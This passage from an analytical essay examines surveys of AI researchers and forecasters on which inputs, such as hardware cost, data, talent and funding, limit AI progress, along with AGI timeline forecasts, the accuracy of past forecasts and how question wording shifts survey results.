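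Suppose companies drop 100 projects, 90 because the technology failed and 10 because the money went elsewhere. Most of the technical failures never reach a customer, so journalists might report only one in thirty of them. They might report half of the other 10, because those had users who complained. The public would then read about three technical failures and five commercial ones, and conclude that cost was the usual reason. Projects that nobody started would not appear in the news.

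The reasons companies give for dropping projects are also doubtful evidence, because executives have an interest in telling shareholders that they stopped a project to use capital better rather than because their engineers had failed. These reasons are easier to judge when someone else continues with the same problem, as Waymo did, but few dropped projects have such a close comparison.

Acemoglu and Linn avoided much of this bias by counting new drugs across whole categories instead of choosing famous ones. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a laboratory's full list of research proposals, with the computing power each team requested, the revenue that managers expected and their decision on each proposal. AI companies keep these lists private, so outsiders mostly learn about projects the companies launched or publicly canceled.

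## What researchers and forecasters say limits progress

AI companies don't publish the proposals they reject, but outsiders can ask researchers what limits their progress. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of a given input.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted. All 352 had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Apparently about 110 of them got the question about inputs, and each of those answered three of its five versions. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

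| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median loss of progress | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | Cost fell 5-fold in ten years instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Better algorithms | Half as much progress, such as insights half as often | 50% | 59 |
| Training data | Half as much effort to enlarge datasets and make them available | 40% | 71 |
| Funding | Half the budget, in universities and companies | 40% | 68 |
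| Researcher effort | Half as many researchers of the same quality | 30% | 71 |

A 5-fold fall in hardware cost is roughly half of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. If progress depended only on the logarithm of hardware cost, the smaller fall would reduce progress by 46%, close to the median answer. The answer about researcher effort suggests diminishing returns. If progress grew with the square root of that effort, halving it would reduce progress by 29%.

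The medians can't be separate shares of progress, because they add up to 210%. If the effects were independent, multiplying what remains after each cut would leave only 6% of the progress, which seems far too little. The inputs overlap, since funding pays for researchers and researchers find better algorithms.

The examples in the questions may also have influenced the answers. AI Impacts gave 20% as an example answer for every input, and also gave 75% for hardware and 50% for researchers. This might explain why hardware ranked above researchers, but not why algorithms did, since the only example for algorithms was 20%.

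People often misjudge what would have happened under different conditions, even in their own work. METR (2026) notes that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR could compare their estimates with a measurement, but nobody can measure how a decade of AI research would have gone if chips had been more expensive.

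AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 responses, and in 2023, with 2,778. In 2023 it contacted researchers who had published in six venues, offered them $50 and got a 15% response rate, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Respondents again thought that AI progress would have suffered most if hardware costs had fallen more slowly. Algorithms, which tied for first in 2016, now ranked near the bottom with researcher effort. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) stress that the inputs differed fairly little in their estimated effects, which counts against the idea that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because so many answered exactly 0% or 100%.

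Hardware prices ranked above funding, which is a little surprising. For the largest models, higher spending has contributed far more than cheaper chips to the growth in computation since 2020. But the question was about AI as a whole, and most researchers' budgets have grown much less than OpenAI's.

### What researchers lack for their own projects

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and got a different ranking. More of them named talent than computing power as important to a project's success. More also said they would prioritize talent if they had extra funding, and more said talent limited which projects they chose. When they rejected a project, they cited a lack of data more often than a lack of computing power.

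The survey's respondents seem to have dealt with a shortage of computing power by changing their projects. More than three-quarters gave it as a reason for revising one, according to *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A group that is short of chips can often train a smaller model, whereas it might have to give up if it couldn't get the data it needed.

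CSET's ranking is consistent with AI Impacts' results because CSET asked mainly about people's own projects, while AI Impacts asked about the whole field. CSET also asked about the field, and 59% of respondents named computing power as the main driver of the past decade's progress. Only 40% named it for the next decade, with more people choosing algorithms. Gilbert + Tobin relay CSET's warning that researchers may have an interest in thinking their own ideas will matter more.

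Suppose a hypothetical university group spends $500,000 a year, including $50,000 on computing. Halving the price of computing would save it $25,000, which is too little to hire another researcher, so the group would reasonably say that it lacks people. But it might not have been able to afford its current work at the computing prices of ten years earlier. People stop complaining about an input once it becomes cheap, even if it contributed a lot to their progress.

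Researchers also adapt to what they can afford. CSET's researchers told AIhub that academics report little concern about access to computing power because they have settled into subfields that need less of it. This is some evidence that cost affects which problems people try. It also means the survey understates the effect, since someone who gave up on large models years ago may no longer feel short of chips. Respondents who used the most computing power were more worried about access to it.

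Musser, lead author of CSET's report, has argued that policy should suit the AI field as a whole and not "a few important but anomalous language models". That is reasonable advice for a government deciding how to support thousands of research groups, but a forecast of when someone will first solve a hard problem depends heavily on the few companies that train those models. CSET also did its survey months before ChatGPT came out.

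### Bottlenecks inside AI companies

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which would give a company 900 times as much research labor. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck, because testing a new algorithm often takes an expensive training run.

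The researchers also thought AI could help them learn more from the same chips by designing better experiments, running them at a smaller scale or looking for improvements that need no large training run. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggests overall progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast.

That range can be converted into elasticities of substitution using the formula for research effort that gives labor and experimental compute equal weight. With 900 times the labor and the same compute, effort doubles if the elasticity is about 0.5 and rises 20-fold if it is about 0.93. The interviews therefore imply that labor can replace some experiments, but the estimates span almost the whole range of elasticities that matters. They are also guesses by five people about a situation none of them has seen.

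An earlier survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked the opposite question, about unlimited computing power, and 51% of participants thought it would at least double the rate of progress in AI research. With the same formula and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited compute would exactly double research effort, so many participants apparently thought that a shortage of ideas or people would soon limit progress instead.

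The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers, and 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. They were judging the models available by early 2025. Even if they are right, cheaper computing could bring AGI sooner by making it easier to search for a different method.

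### A panel's dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament whose spending forecasts proved too low. In June 2025 it began a three-year panel that regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about AGI collected in spring 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.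 If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050.

It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives a rough overall forecast. (It is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
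|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

Because of the price limit, the panel is forecasting when AGI will be practical for at least some buyers, which could be later than its first demonstration. AI Impacts set a stricter condition for what it calls high-level machine intelligence, which has to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The difference between the two price conditions may not matter much. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, a system that costs five times as much as a person would cost the same within about a year.

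The panel also expected private investment in AI to reach $260 billion a year by 2030, twice the 2024 level, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). That is growth of about 12% a year. The figure leaves out what companies like Amazon spend on their own data centers, so it can't be compared with capital expenditure. In late 2025 the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That would be growth of about 17% a year, far slower than the recent growth in AI computing. The forecast could be right even if AI computing keeps growing at its recent rate for a while, because these data centers also do other work and newer chips do more with the same electricity.

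### How earlier forecasts turned out

The panel has tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

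The five-year error comes from a test with only 15 hard problems. According to a comment on the institute's article, the leading models had each solved one, though not always the same one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had in effect expected two, so they were too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is a small basis for judging by how much. The institute's earlier research adds support for the pattern, since experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other tests, including MMLU.

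Something similar happened with METR's time horizons. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed.

The same experts gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. A time horizon that started at 1.5 hours and doubled every seven months would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, so the experts seem to have expected progress to slow well below its long-run trend. A shortage of money or chips could cause such a slowdown, but the median forecast doesn't show why they expected one.

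Researchers have also been too optimistic. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of AI Impacts' survey results that researchers in later rounds gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks included in the 2016 survey.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated spending on AI. Participants in a study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave a better than 75% chance that the compute used in the largest training runs would keep doubling every 3.4 months for ten years. No company or government could have paid for that increase of about 40 billion-fold. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected far too little spending. AI researchers have no special knowledge of how much investors will spend, so their views on budgets deserve less weight than their accounts of what their own projects lack.

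### How the wording changes the answer

Even a perfectly informed group could give misleading answers to a badly chosen question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half its respondents in what year the chance that high-level machine intelligence exists would reach 50%, and asked the other half how likely it was to exist by certain years. The 50% point was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's.

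Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast even more. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Before answering, respondents asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of obstacles.

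Opinion can also shift quickly. The forecast date for tasks moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the next 14 months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. An average can also hide a lot of disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey question about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

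The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a report because of how it had worded a survey question, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The question asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that this asks for a forecast of other people's opinions. A panelist who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects a quarter of the others to say that it was, would correctly answer 25% while believing the chance of rapid progress is zero.

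Answers to the 2026 question about AGI also depend on when each panelist expects the others to acknowledge that it has arrived. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most of the panel will take another five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045.
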